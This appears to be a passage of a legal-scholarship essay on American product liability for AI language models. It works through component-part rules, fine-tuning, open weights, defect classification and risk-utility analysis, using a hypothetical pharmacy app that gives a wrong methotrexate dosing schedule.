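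Judging text by its use makes a stronger case against the pharmacy app than against the model underneath. The deployer sells the app for one practical purpose, like a chart. The developer sells a model that customers use to draft contracts, write sonnets and answer questions about drugs, and no single comparison covers all those uses. Conway's phrase "so far as" at least allows a court to decide claim by claim, and the law on electricity provides a precedent. Many American courts treat electricity as a product only after it has passed through the customer's meter, even though the current in the power line outside is physically the same. A court could likewise treat a model's output as a product when a company supplies it as dosing instructions, but not when the same model writes a poem.

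## Who counts as the manufacturer

If a court accepts that the pharmacy app is a product, the patient still has to decide whom to sue. The company that sold the app is the obvious defendant, because strict liability applies to commercial sellers of defective products. But it is small and may be unable to pay, especially if other patients sue too. The model's developer has more money, but it sold the patient nothing and may never have heard of the app.

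### What each company controls

The developer chooses the training text, trains the model, and decides whether to sell access or publish the weights. It can test the model on general questions, but not inside an app that hasn't been built yet. A fine-tuner chooses the extra examples and can compare the model's answers before and after. The app maker writes the system prompt, adds filters, and decides what the app is for, so it can test the questions its own customers will ask. In the dosage example, one company is both the fine-tuner and the app maker. A host rents out the computers and usually has no control over the model's answers, although it can change them slightly if it compresses the weights to save memory. A business user, such as a pharmacy that uses the app, decides whether a pharmacist checks an answer before a patient acts on it.

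*The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg's study of European law, proposes dividing the testing in the same way. The developer would test the base model on standard benchmarks and publish the results, and whoever customises the model would test it again in its intended setting. The essay *Responsibility follows control* similarly argues that responsibility for harm should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choice. This principle is sensible, but American courts already have a more specific rule for products that several companies helped to make.

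### The component-part rule

Section 5 of the Third Restatement sets out two branches of liability for companies that supply parts for other companies' products. Under the defective-part branch, a supplier is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm, as when a flawed tyre bursts on a new truck. Under the participation branch, a supplier can be liable even for a sound part. The claimant must show that the supplier "substantially participates" in integrating the part into the design of the finished product, that the integration made the product defective, and that this defect caused the harm.

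The Supreme Court of Tennessee adopted the rule in *Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation* (2001). McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses in a microwave oven factory. Komatsu had fitted each press with a light curtain, an infrared beam that stops the line when something interrupts it. But the factory's layout put a robot in the path of the last beam, and the line could run only with that light curtain off. Davis reached in to remove a piece of scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. A federal court ruled for Komatsu because the press was safe when it left Komatsu's factory. A federal appeals court then asked the Tennessee court to clarify state law, and the Tennessee judges noted that every court to consider such a rule had accepted it.

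The reason, according to the Restatement's commentary, is that suppliers who had to answer for every product containing their parts would need enough expertise to check the work of all their customers. Under the commentary, a supplier participates substantially if it designs a part specially for the finished product, helps the buyer alter the product to accept the part, or plays a large role in choosing the part. Building a part to the buyer's specifications is not enough, and neither is technical service or advice on its own.

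### Google's position in Garcia

Google was the supplier in Garcia's case. According to her complaint, the founders of Character Technologies developed a language model called LaMDA while working at Google, which refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to start their own company, and Google later provided it with cloud computing. Google responded that it had neither made nor distributed the app, and that the complaint identified no Google part inside it.

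In the Garcia order, Judge Conway agreed with Google on one point. Google had not supplied a component if Garcia meant only that the app used technology similar to LaMDA's, which Google had made public. Conway cited *Levine v. Wyeth* (2010), in which generic drug makers had copied the labels of brand-name drugs. The copying did not make the brand-name companies component suppliers.

But Garcia also alleged that Google built the first version of the app's model and contributed intellectual property and AI technology to its development. Conway held that this was enough to treat Google as a supplier. She cited the specialised chips Google provided as evidence of substantial participation. According to the complaint, the app "wouldn't be a product" without them. The alleged defect was the model's human manner, which led Setzer to read too much into its words.

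Conway's reasoning about the chips is generous to Garcia. She contrasted Google with the defendant in *Bearint v. Johnson Controls* (2006), which had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn and still had not substantially participated in integrating them. Renting out chips, however many, gives a company less say in the finished product than co-designing a part of it, and the commentary excludes technical services on their own. The allegation that Google built the original model is a better basis for liability, but because of the settlement, no jury is likely to test it.

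Conway also let Garcia pursue Google for aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia alleged that Google's researchers had studied the dangers of its models. Conway distinguished the Supreme Court's decision in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), which concerned services open to everyone, because Google had allegedly tailored its services to Character Technologies' needs. A developer that sells identical access to thousands of customers has a much better defence to both claims.

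Sayidali's *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* advises model suppliers to consider how their models will behave in other companies' products, and perhaps to require safety tests or content filters before customers can use them. This would probably make the products safer, but it could also increase a supplier's legal risk, because a supplier that reviews each customer's design is closer to participating in it. The exclusion for technical advice reduces this risk but does not remove it, so the participation branch gives suppliers some reason to know little about their customers.

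### Raw material or designed part?

Most model developers have less to do with their customers' apps than Google allegedly had with Character.AI. Their liability depends mainly on whether the model itself is defective. They would benefit if courts compared models to sand or steel, because suppliers of raw materials rarely lose such cases unless the material is contaminated.

Courts also protect makers of parts with many uses. In *Pantazis v. Mack Trucks* (2017), the Massachusetts Appeals Court considered the death of a man whose clothing had caught in a spinning joint under his dump truck. Mack had sold only the cab, engine and chassis, which buyers could turn into anything from a flatbed to a fire engine. Someone else had added the dumping machinery. The man's widow argued that Mack had foreseen the danger, since its manual warned about it. The court held that the maker of a non-defective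 part generally has no duty to warn of dangers that others create by adding to it, even if it could have foreseen them.

Fischer (2002) gives a similar example in *Product Liability*. DuPont developed Teflon for industry, and a few companies bought small amounts for medical implants, some of which injured patients. Courts consistently refused to make DuPont investigate whether Teflon was suitable for implants. The research would probably have cost more than the sales brought in, so DuPont would have stopped selling to medical companies.

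A developer can make the same argument about medicines. It cannot study every field where customers might use its model, and a table of maximum doses would be useless in an app that drafts contracts. Fischer recommends using three factors from *Verge v. Ford* (1978) to decide who should have added a missing safety device: the custom of the trade, who knows more about the danger, and at which stage adding the device is most practical. In that case, a garbage truck without a reversing alarm backed into a worker. Ford, which made the chassis, was not liable because only some of its trucks needed an alarm. Under these factors, the app maker is responsible for adding a methotrexate check.

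The comparison with raw materials is much weaker when the complaint is about the model's own answers. Steel has to be cut and shaped before it is useful in a car, but the developer has already trained its model to answer questions, which is what it did for the patient. The Supreme Court of California drew a similar line in *Ramos v. Brenntag Specialties* (2016), in which a foundry worker blamed his lung disease on fumes and dust from the metals and minerals he worked with. The suppliers could not use the component-part rule, because the worker blamed the materials themselves, used as the suppliers intended, and not a finished product made from them. On similar grounds, the court distinguished raw asbestos from ordinary components when the asbestos itself injures the user, even after a manufacturer has built it into another product. A model is arguably in the same position when an app displays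 its answer unchanged.

*Brady v. Calsol* (2015), another California case, decided by the Court of Appeal, sets out four conditions for protecting a supplier. The material must not be inherently dangerous, the supplier must sell it in bulk to a sophisticated buyer, the buyer must change it substantially, and the supplier must have only a limited role in designing the end product. Two mechanics with leukaemia had blamed a solvent made from mineral spirits, which contain the carcinogen benzene. Calsol, which had distributed the spirits, failed to show that they were not inherently dangerous. The judges thought it fair to expect a supplier to understand the dangers of its own product, since this does not require knowing every customer's business.

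A claimant could say the same about a model's tendency to state false things confidently. But every general-purpose model has this tendency to some degree, so if it counted as an inherent danger, no developer would meet the first condition. A court would need to know how often the model is wrong and about what.

The closest precedent may be *Beauchamp v. Russell* (1982), which Fischer discusses. A box-stacking machine closed on a worker because an air valve left pressure in its lines after the power was off. The valve had many uses and could cause this problem in many kinds of machine, and its maker was best placed to know that. The court let a jury decide whether the valve's maker should have warned the company that built the stacker. Developers are similarly well placed to discover how often their models invent or confuse facts, while app makers know which factual errors could injure their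 customers. We think dividing responsibility this way is better than treating the model as a raw material, because it gives both companies something they can do.

### Fine-tuning changes the part

Section 402A requires that a product reach the user "without substantial change" but, as Fischer complains, does not explain when a change is substantial. The number of fine-tuning examples is a poor guide because, as Hacker and Holweg point out, even a little fine-tuning can alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly. They therefore criticise a proposal from the European Commission's AI Office to treat a company as the provider of a modified model only if it uses at least a third of the computing power that went into the original. A pharmacy company that fine-tuned a model on several thousand questions and answers would use a tiny fraction of that. Hacker and Holweg would keep the threshold but add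 a review of what could go wrong, and anyone whose changes create a major risk would count as a new provider. They argue that such a provider should also count as a manufacturer under the Directive.

Zhang goes further in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, arguing that the law should stop treating fine-tuning as an ordinary use of a model, because it changes what the model does and how risky it is. This argument is persuasive for the pharmacy company, which chose the examples and changed the weights. But the company did not necessarily cause every later error, since most of the model's behaviour still comes from the original training.

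Hacker and Holweg assign liability according to what caused the harmful answer. Engineers would test the unmodified model with the same question that led to that answer. If it also produced the harmful answer in a statistically significant number of cases, the original developer would be liable; otherwise, only the company that modified the model would be. If both contributed, each could be liable for the whole loss.

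This is hard when errors are rare. Suppose the engineers ask the base model and the app about methotrexate a thousand times each, and the base model gives no wrong answers while the app gives four. If both had the same error rate, all four errors would come from the app about one time in sixteen, which misses the usual one-in-twenty threshold for statistical significance. With ten thousand questions each, no errors from the base model and forty from the app would leave little doubt that the app is less accurate. An American civil court needs only to find a claim more likely than not, so it might accept the smaller test. But either test requires that someone kept the original model, and if the model is hosted, only the developer may have a copy.

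### Released weights

A developer can't recall published weights or see what people do with their copies. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also bypass the model's safeguards by fine-tuning it or by writing prompts designed to do so ("jailbreaking").

*Levine* would have protected Google if Google had only made similar technology public, because someone who reads a description of LaMDA still has to build a model. That protection doesn't seem to extend to this developer, because someone who downloads the weights has the part itself.

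Giving the weights away is not a complete defence either. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that the supposed immunity of open-source developers rests on a discredited theory that charities cannot be sued for the harm they do. Product liability may be unavailable, because section 5 applies only to those in the business of selling or distributing parts. Ramakrishnan lists open-source release among the limits on its scope in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*. A company that publishes weights to attract customers to its paid services is probably in that business, but a university laboratory probably isn't. A claimant could still sue the laboratory for negligence.

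Liability is harder to settle when somebody strips out the safeguards and a third person is hurt. Developers would struggle to argue that this is unforeseeable, since Partnership on AI (2024), a non-profit group, warned that people can fine-tune open models to get around their guardrails and then produce fake images for harassment or fraud. Under the reasoning in *Pantazis*, foreseeing a danger does not make the supplier liable if somebody else created it. But Hacker and Holweg cite a 1995 Ohio case in which the court said that a design can be defective because it does not guard against foreseeable misuse. The two positions are compatible if the court asks whether the safeguard itself was badly made. A developer whose safeguards disappear after an hour of fine-tuning is in a weaker position than one whose safeguards take an expert months to remove, if the claimant can show that a sturdier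 version was possible.

Removing safeguards has little to do with the methotrexate error, since no safeguard was preventing it. Publishing the weights may even help the patient in a case like this, because the patient's expert can download the original weights and run the question through them ten thousand times without the developer's cooperation.

### Three versions of the dosage example

In forty of every ten thousand answers, the app wrongly tells patients to take methotrexate daily. Suppose engineers test it at three stages. The table shows the number of wrong answers per ten thousand in different scenarios, each with a different origin for the error.

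| Origin of the error | Base model | After fine-tuning | Complete app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| App's instructions | 0 | 0 | 40 |

In every version, the patient can sue the app maker as the seller of the finished product. Only the developer's position changes. (All of this assumes that such an error rate is a defect, which the patient would still have to prove.)

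If the base model already made the error, the developer supplied a defective part and is liable even if it knew nothing about the app. Its best defence is the Teflon argument, that it never offered the model for medical use and could not afford to test it on every drug. That defence is weak if the developer advertises its model for health questions.

In the dosage example, if fine-tuning introduced the error, perhaps because nearly all the training examples concerned drugs that people take every day, the model was sound when the developer supplied it, and the patient would have to rely on the participation branch. The fine-tuning ran on the developer's servers, because the developer keeps the weights there, but an automatic service that accepts any customer's file looks like the technical help that the commentary excludes. The developer would be more likely to be liable if its engineers had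 helped to choose the training examples. On Judge Conway's reasoning about Google's chips, even supplying the computing power might count as participation, but this would make almost every developer that offers fine-tuning a participant in its customers' designs.

In the last version, the system prompt includes an instruction to turn every prescription into a simple daily routine, and without that instruction the model gives the weekly schedule every time. The developer is in much the same position as Komatsu, whose press had a working safety device until someone set up the factory in a way that made it ineffective. The patient's lawyer could still argue that a well-designed model would refuse to make a weekly drug daily, whatever its instructions. The New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division (2008) held that the maker of a part is liable for a missing safety device if the claimant proves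 that fitting one was feasible and practical. A developer can probably train a model to put a drug's correct schedule ahead of an app's style instructions, but it cannot anticipate every bad instruction a customer might write.

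## Manufacturing defect or design defect in a trained model

The methotrexate patient can show that the pharmacy app gives the wrong schedule four times in a thousand, but an error rate does not by itself establish a legal defect. The patient also has to say what kind of defect it is, which largely determines how hard the case will be. Only a manufacturing defect would make the companies liable no matter how careful they had been. For a design defect, the patient usually has to prove that a safer alternative was possible, which requires expert witnesses, money and access to the model.

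### A departure from what the maker intended

The argument for a manufacturing defect starts from the fact that neither company wanted the app to display "once daily". The app maker's fine-tuning examples were meant to teach correct schedules. A general-purpose developer's intentions used to be harder to establish, but some developers now publish long documents describing how they want their models to behave. Examples are Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, which includes avoiding factual errors among its aims. Ramakrishnan also cites the safety commitments that many developers have made to governments, though as grounds for a duty of care and not as evidence of a design. A lawyer could compare a wrong answer with any of these documents and argue that the product departed from its maker's stated intention.

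The companies can't rebut this argument by saying they expected some errors, because a kettle factory that expects an occasional loose wire is still liable for it.

But a behaviour specification is not much like a blueprint. An engineer can measure a kettle against its drawings, but no drawing shows what a model's billions of weights should be. McCarter & English's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability*, a law firm's guide, notes that engineers judge a model by the accuracy of its output, and asks whether unexpected misbehaviour might therefore be a design defect. Behaviour specifications are also partly aspirations. A developer can state a goal without having designed a model that meets it, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec.

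Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University who leads the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, thinks that treating such goals as the design would have perverse results. His article, summarised in The ALI Adviser's *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, compares them with an airbag. The manufacturer intends the airbag to inflate under certain physical conditions. If it inflates correctly and the passenger is still hurt, the airbag has done what the manufacturer intended. AI developers tend instead to state safety measures as outcomes, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Every crash or harmful message would then depart from the design, and even a careful developer would have to pay for it. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

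The same reasoning would discourage developers from publishing specifications. A company that published a hundred pages of intended behaviour would give claimants far more possible departures to cite than one that promised only "a helpful assistant". Geistfeld would instead ask whether the product performed more dangerously than consumers expect, given an adequate warning of its inherent risks. That removes the disincentive, but it makes liability depend heavily on the warning. If "AI can make mistakes" were an adequate warning, consumers would have little basis for expecting any particular behaviour.

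Published specifications are probably more useful to a claimant who alleges a design defect. Suppose a developer's specification required trainers to reward short answers about medicines, even when a longer answer would mention an unusual dosing schedule. A patient harmed by such an answer could use the specification as evidence that the developer weighed the danger and accepted it, without having to argue that the document was a blueprint of the finished model.

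### Every copy has the same weights

The usual distinction between the two defects suggests that the error in the dosage example was not a manufacturing defect. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) attributes a manufacturing defect to a deviation from the maker's normal process, and in this example the normal process worked. The patient's phone used the same weights as everyone else's, and the computer drew a token at random, as its programmers intended. Had the patient asked again a minute later, the app would almost certainly have given the weekly schedule, whereas a manufacturing defect such as a loose wire in a kettle would still be there the next time the kettle was used.

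Some failures of AI systems would still be manufacturing defects. One of the developer's servers might hold a damaged copy of the weights and give bad answers that the other servers do not. Or an employee of the app maker might upload a draft file of training examples, full of known mistakes, instead of the corrected one. Every user would then get the same faulty app, but it would still depart from the intended design, just as a month's worth of kettles made with the wrong solder would. In both cases an investigator can compare what the company made with what it specifically meant to make, rather than with a general wish for correct answers.

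A claimant could reply that the unit is the answer, not the app. If a bottling plant fills 10,000 bottles on one line and a single bottle comes out with a cracked neck, that bottle has a manufacturing defect even though the line is the same for every bottle. The app likewise produces thousands of answers with one set of weights, and the patient received a bad answer.

Treating a sentence as the defective unit is the best version of the manufacturing argument, but it undermines the patient's case that the app is a product at all. The patient would be asking for strict liability for a sentence, as the mushroom foragers did, and could no longer rely on the Garcia order. The patient can avoid this problem by treating the app as the product, but every copy of the app is the same, so the patient can't point to a defective copy that differs from the others.

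### One wrong answer in ten thousand

Suppose the two companies improve the app until it gives the right schedule 9,999 times in 10,000. If 5,000 patients a year ask about methotrexate, about one patient every two years will read "once daily", down from twenty a year. If wrong answers are manufacturing defects, that patient can recover as easily as each of the twenty could. If they are design defects, the patient has to find a design that does better than one error in 10,000, and the companies can reply that they have already removed 39 of every 40 errors.

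So whether an error counts as a manufacturing defect or a design defect matters most when the product rarely makes errors. If an app makes four errors in a thousand, a patient has a reasonable chance of proving a design defect, because other apps may well do better. If it makes one in 10,000, the patient may not find a better app to compare it with.

Making the companies pay for that last error would not necessarily be harsh. They would pay less as errors became rarer, and they could spread the cost of one hospital stay every two years over all their users, as the enterprise liability scholars wanted. But the methotrexate question is one among millions. A general-purpose developer would be strictly liable for rare errors about wiring, mushrooms and tax, but could not charge for all the cases in which its model corrected somebody else's mistake.

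Medicines are a closer comparison than bottles. Geistfeld, interviewed in Consumer Finance Monitor's *AI Liability Comes Into Focus* (2026), compares AI models to a drug with a 3% chance of a side effect. Geistfeld is discussing how to prove causation, but the comparison also helps with classifying the defect. The tablet taken by an unlucky patient doesn't have a manufacturing defect, because it is chemically the same as the others. If 3% is too high, the fault lies in the formula. The comparison isn't perfect, since a drug's side effects depend partly on the patient's body, while the app's error depends on a random draw that the company runs. However, the company could have set the app to always choose the most probable token. How much randomness to allow is a design decision, so this difference also favours calling the error a design defect.

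### What the design consists of

A kettle's design is what its engineers drew, but several things could count as the design of a trained model. A claimant's chances of success depend on which one the court examines.

If the weights alone were the model's design, the patient would have to prove a better alternative set of weights, which no expert knows how to write by hand.

The training data and rewards are closer to the ordinary meaning of design, because employees choose them for reasons that a court can examine. Geistfeld's example is a diagnostic model trained only on white men, which will foreseeably perform worse on other patients. An expert can criticise that choice and describe a better one without understanding any of the model's weights. Geistfeld also compares a model's architecture, the general structure of the formula, to the frame of a car, because each version has its own risks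 and benefits, and courts have long weighed such trade-offs in product cases.

If the design is the recipe, however, the weights are the product manufactured from it. Two training runs with the same data and rewards can produce somewhat different models, because the weights start from random values and the examples may arrive in a different order. An unusually bad run would look like a manufacturing defect. Courts could test for this in the dosage example, since repeating a fine-tuning run on several thousand examples is cheap. If nine out of ten runs produced models that reliably gave the weekly schedule, and the app maker had released the tenth, the patient would have a plausible manufacturing defect claim. But the developer's original training run may have cost many millions of dollars, so there is usually no other run to compare it with.

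The widest candidate is the whole system, including the system prompt, the filters and the randomness setting. This fits the Third Restatement best, because section 2 defines a defect in the product, and the patient used an app, not a bare set of weights. It also lets the patient propose more alternative designs, such as adding a table that blocks a daily schedule. But it can't make the developer responsible for everything in the app, and Geistfeld too would tie each company's obligations to what it can control. A court could therefore examine the whole app in the claim against its maker, and the model with its own safeguards in the claim against the developer.

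### Inferring a defect from the accident

Sometimes a claimant can't identify the defect but can show that sound products don't behave as this one did. Section 3 of the Third Restatement, quoted in *Coates v. Ford Motor Company* (Porter, 2026), lets a court infer a defect if the accident was "of a kind that ordinarily occurs as a result of product defect" and was not solely the result of causes other than a defect present at sale. This rule, called the malfunction doctrine, grew out of the negligence rule *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). That name comes from an English case of 1863, in which a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by. The victim could not know what had happened inside the warehouse, but barrels do not usually fall from windows unless someone has been careless.

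The doctrine has already helped claimants in a case involving software. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) describes the litigation over Toyota cars that accelerated without warning. In 2013, a federal court in California let the claims proceed even though the claimants' expert could not identify with certainty a software bug that would open the throttle.

*Coates* is less encouraging. Millentine Coates was driving a 2002 Ford Explorer in the Virgin Islands in 2016 when, by her account, the airbags inflated for no reason and she crashed into a hillside. The module that controlled the airbags had recorded nothing. Her expert recommended taking it apart, but nobody did. Coates argued that the missing data was equivalent to a destroyed product. Judge Porter disagreed, holding that the doctrine exists for people who can't inspect the product through no fault of their own, typically because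 it is lost or destroyed. He acknowledged that courts are split on this. He also thought Coates would have lost anyway, because after fourteen years, three owners and several repairs, the fault might not have been Ford's.

A developer could use *Coates* to argue that its model still exists, that a court can order access to it, and that a product is not lost merely because it is hard to understand. The patient could reasonably reply that Coates had left an obvious test undone, whereas the patient's experts might run every test they can think of and still have no explanation. The patient could also cite a model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, which states that developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the training data and evaluation results. And if the developer has replaced the model since the accident without keeping a copy, the product is lost.

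Judge Porter's reasoning about control also helps the patient. He was wary of the doctrine partly because a product has normally left its maker's hands by the time of an accident, so somebody else may have damaged it. A model that runs on the developer's own servers has not left the developer's hands, which makes it more like the barrel in the warehouse than the car on the highway. However, the app maker's fine-tuning and instructions remain possible causes.

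The known error rate is a more serious obstacle. In *Black v. DJO Global, Inc.* (Brody, 2021), Linda Black suffered second-degree burns from electrode pads during physical therapy. Her therapist stated that he had given nearly 300,000 such treatments without burning anyone until he used one lot of pads, which burned Black and three other patients. An employee had thrown the pads away, so this was the kind of case the doctrine is meant for. The Idaho Supreme Court still ruled against her. Because the stimulator's manual listed burns as a known risk, a jury could not infer that a defect caused the burn.

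If courts applied that rule literally to AI, no plaintiff could use the doctrine, since every developer tells users that its model makes mistakes. The reasoning is also doubtful in the original case, because a rare risk of burns does not explain four burns from one lot after many years with none, if the therapist's account was right. For the pharmacy app, a sensible court would ask whether the app made such errors more often than a sound product of that kind would. One wrong schedule in 10,000 answers would not support an inference of a defect, but four in 1,000 might if similar apps make only one such error in 10,000. A patient with those figures, however, would already have evidence of a safer product and would hardly need the inference.

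The doctrine is therefore most useful for sudden changes. If the app had given the weekly schedule for a year and then, after an update, told every patient to take methotrexate daily, a jury could reasonably infer that something had gone wrong without knowing what. Beglinger argues in *A Broken Theory* that courts need a new doctrine for surgical robots. He describes the existing one as requiring claimants to rule out abnormal use and other reasonable causes of the malfunction.

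### What researchers can trace inside a model

Claimants would rarely need to rely on inference if experts could trace an error to its source. Interpretability research, which studies how models produce answers internally, has made some of this possible. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic described a method for tracing a model's intermediate steps. They built a more readable substitute for part of the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku model, mapped which internal features influenced which, and checked the map by altering features in the original model. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they replaced those features with ones for California, it answered "Sacramento".

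The researchers also found a cause of some invented facts. By default, the model tended to decline questions about people it had no information on, but features for familiar names switched that tendency off. This could happen even when the model had no information beyond the name, and it then made something up. An expert witness could give this sort of causal explanation. But the method produced satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and analyzing even a short prompt could take hours.

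Suppose an expert used the method on the methotrexate question and found that features for common daily tablets had outweighed those for methotrexate. The jury would learn how the model arrived at "once daily", but not which training examples had strengthened those features or what the companies should have done differently. The expert could better answer those questions by experimenting on the training, for instance by removing some examples about daily drugs, repeating the fine-tuning and counting the errors again. Such an experiment can link a human choice to an error rate even if nobody understands the steps in between.

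Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*, make the bolder claim that fabrication is partly deterministic and therefore a foreseeable result of design, not a random glitch. They represent each kind of text in a legal brief by a few numbers and calculate what a highly simplified model would write next. After six steps of sound legal analysis, the model switches to an invented case. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on numbers the researchers chose. On the scale that matters most as sound analysis accumulates, they gave sound analysis 0.8 and invented cases 0.9, so a long enough run of sound analysis was bound to lead to an invented case. Their model also always picks the highest-scoring option, so it can't explain why an app gives two different answers to the same question. They are still right that fabrication is foreseeable,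 but for the simpler reason that developers can measure error rates in advance.

### Whether the existing categories are enough

Dickinson, who opposes special legislation for new technologies, thinks existing law is adequate. He concedes that design-defect claims are difficult when nobody can identify a fault, as when a self-driving car swerves to avoid an obstacle that isn't there. But courts would still have familiar options: they could apply full strict liability, infer carelessness from the accident, or leave victims to rely on their own insurance. The last option would cover some of the methotrexate patient's hospital bill but would give the app's makers no reason to improve the app.

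Other scholars think AI puts too much strain on ordinary liability rules. Ramakrishnan quotes two law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin, who predicted that trials over automated vehicles would become costly examinations of "esoteric, alleged engineering failures". According to Dickinson, David Vladeck thinks ordinary rules work well when a human act caused the accident, but he proposes strict liability for fully autonomous machines when nobody can assign fault. According to an abstract of another Geistfeld article on LexBlog, many tort scholars have concluded that proving negligence or a defect will usually be infeasible for harms caused by AI, and the mainstream theory treats this difficulty as a justification for holding the companies that sell AI strictly liable. Geistfeld objects that the theory is biased toward strict liability.

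Geistfeld argues that the problem of opacity is real but "overstated". Courts judge whether a driver was careful without examining the driver's brain, and they could judge many AI systems by their behaviour too. Where opacity does prevent proof, he expects targeted rules of strict liability to be necessary. He seems right about the dosage example at its original error rate, because the patient can prove a design defect with error counts and comparisons, without explaining the weights.

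Ramakrishnan, who is drafting the American Law Institute's principles with Geistfeld, would move the malfunction doctrine into negligence law. A claimant who showed that a model had behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. Clearly flawed behavior might include acts that would be crimes or intentional wrongs if a person committed them, or violations of a clear expectation of safety. Telling a patient to take a weekly drug every day would probably violate such an expectation. Ramakrishnan proposes this partly because most people who understand these models well enough to testify work for the developers, used to work for them, or depend on them for access.

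The patient who receives the one wrong answer in 10,000 is the hardest case for all of these approaches. That patient would reach a jury under Ramakrishnan's rule, but the jury could still decide that the companies had been careful. The patient would win under strict liability for every departure from intent, but would probably lose under an ordinary design claim unless somebody had already built a better app.

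## Proving that a safer design was available

Because a wrong answer like "once daily" usually counts as a design defect, the methotrexate patient has to show that the app's design was too dangerous. American courts judge this by whether the product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect (the consumer-expectations test) or whether a safer version would have been worth its cost (the risk-utility test). States differ over which test applies. California, where the coordinated suits against OpenAI are pending, has let claimants rely on either since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

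### What an ordinary user expects

The consumer-expectations test comes from the commentary on section 402A. A product fails the test if it is more dangerous than an ordinary buyer, with the knowledge common in the community, would expect. The claimant doesn't have to propose a better design and often needs no expert. If the handle comes off a kettle full of boiling water, jurors can decide from their own experience of kettles.

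The California Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994). A driver had badly injured her ankles when a collision pushed her car's front wheel back into the floor under her feet. The court reasoned that ordinary drivers do not know how a wheel should behave in such a crash, so a jury should weigh the design's risks and benefits instead. It kept the test for failures that everyday experience covers, such as a car that explodes while stopped at a traffic light.

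Many people now have everyday experience of chatbots, but their expectations depend on the task. They want the model to make things up when they ask for a bedtime story but not when they ask for a drug dose, and the developer sells the same model for both uses. They also don't expect a particular error rate. Most users know that chatbots make mistakes, yet nobody who asks about a prescription expects a wrong answer. If a jury decides that users expect no errors, every error is a defect, but if it decides that they expect some, the patient may lose however often the app is wrong.

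The standard also depends on how well existing products work. If chatbots are unreliable for years, people will come to expect little of them, and the makers of bad ones will be safer from lawsuits. As models improve, the standard should rise again.

The test gives clearer answers for the pharmacy app than for the model underneath, because the app has one purpose. It can also cover behaviour that nobody would expect from any consumer product. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, argue in their *First Amended Complaint* that a reasonable consumer would not expect a chatbot to become a child's trusted confidant and then give him instructions for suicide. If they can prove that this happened, a jury could judge the failure without an error rate, as it could with the car exploding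 at the traffic light. The Raines also argue that consumers expect safety features not to "degrade" in normal use. This argument is less persuasive, because many users don't know which safety features a chatbot has.

### Weighing the harm avoided against the cost

Under the Third Restatement, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and the product is not reasonably safe without it. A reasonable alternative design is a feasible safer version that the claimant says the maker should have used. The risk-utility test can be written as an inequality. The design is defective if

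*harm avoided by the alternative > added cost of the alternative, including lost usefulness.*

The Third Restatement puts the burden of proof on the claimant. California's rule in *Barker* is more favorable to claimants. Once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the maker has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This matters a good deal for AI because the maker holds most of the evidence. Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015) and declined to make claimants prove an alternative design.

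The figures in this dosage example are invented. The app answers one million questions about medicines a year and gets one in 10,000 wrong, or 100 a year, about twenty of which are the methotrexate error. Only 2% of the errors injure anyone, because most users notice the mistake, check with a pharmacist, or take a wrong dose that does them no harm. That makes two injuries a year, which cost $500,000 each, or $1 million in total.

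The patient's expert proposes a check that compares each answer with a drug reference and withholds any answer that conflicts with it. The check costs $300,000 a year to run and stops 80% of the errors, which avoids $800,000 of harm a year. But it also refuses some valid questions, and each of these refusals costs the user $20, mostly in time spent phoning a pharmacist.

| Valid questions wrongly refused | Lost usefulness | Total cost | Harm avoided | Is the app's design defective? |
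|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 | $500,000 | $800,000 | Yes |
| 2.5% | $500,000 | $800,000 | $800,000 | Break-even |
| 5% | $1,000,000 | $1,300,000 | $800,000 | No |

The app is the same in every row. Whether it is defective depends on how often a check would refuse good questions. Nobody has built that check, so to find out, somebody has to build a trial version and run it on real users' questions, which the company holds.

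The result also depends on how much the app is used. If it answered only 200,000 questions a year, the check would avoid $160,000 of harm but cost $300,000 to run. The app's design would then not be defective, and a patient with exactly the same injury would have no claim based on this check. That is economically defensible, since society would spend more on the check than it saved, but it is hard to explain to the patient.

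The $20 figure also excludes injuries to people who guess after being refused an answer. Suppose one wrongly refused user in 50,000 is injured this way. At a refusal rate of 1%, the check would cause one injury every five years, adding $100,000 to its yearly cost. The check would still be worth having, but by a smaller margin.

The patient has a better chance with a narrower design, such as a table that blocks a daily methotrexate schedule when the user has rheumatoid arthritis. Twenty errors a year, each with a 2% chance of injury, cause $200,000 in expected harm. A table that stops 95% of them avoids $190,000 of that harm. If the table costs $20,000 a year to maintain and wrongly blocks 50 valid questions, at a total cost of $1,000, the harm avoided is about nine times the cost.

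The company can reply that this is hindsight, because the patient singled out methotrexate after the accident, whereas the company would have had to prepare in advance for every drug with an unusual schedule. That would be a good answer for an obscure drug, but accidental daily use of methotrexate is a notorious error. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American non-profit, has long advised hospitals to set their ordering software to default to a weekly schedule for oral methotrexate and to block daily orders until someone confirms the reason. The patient could therefore point to a safer design that hospitals already use.

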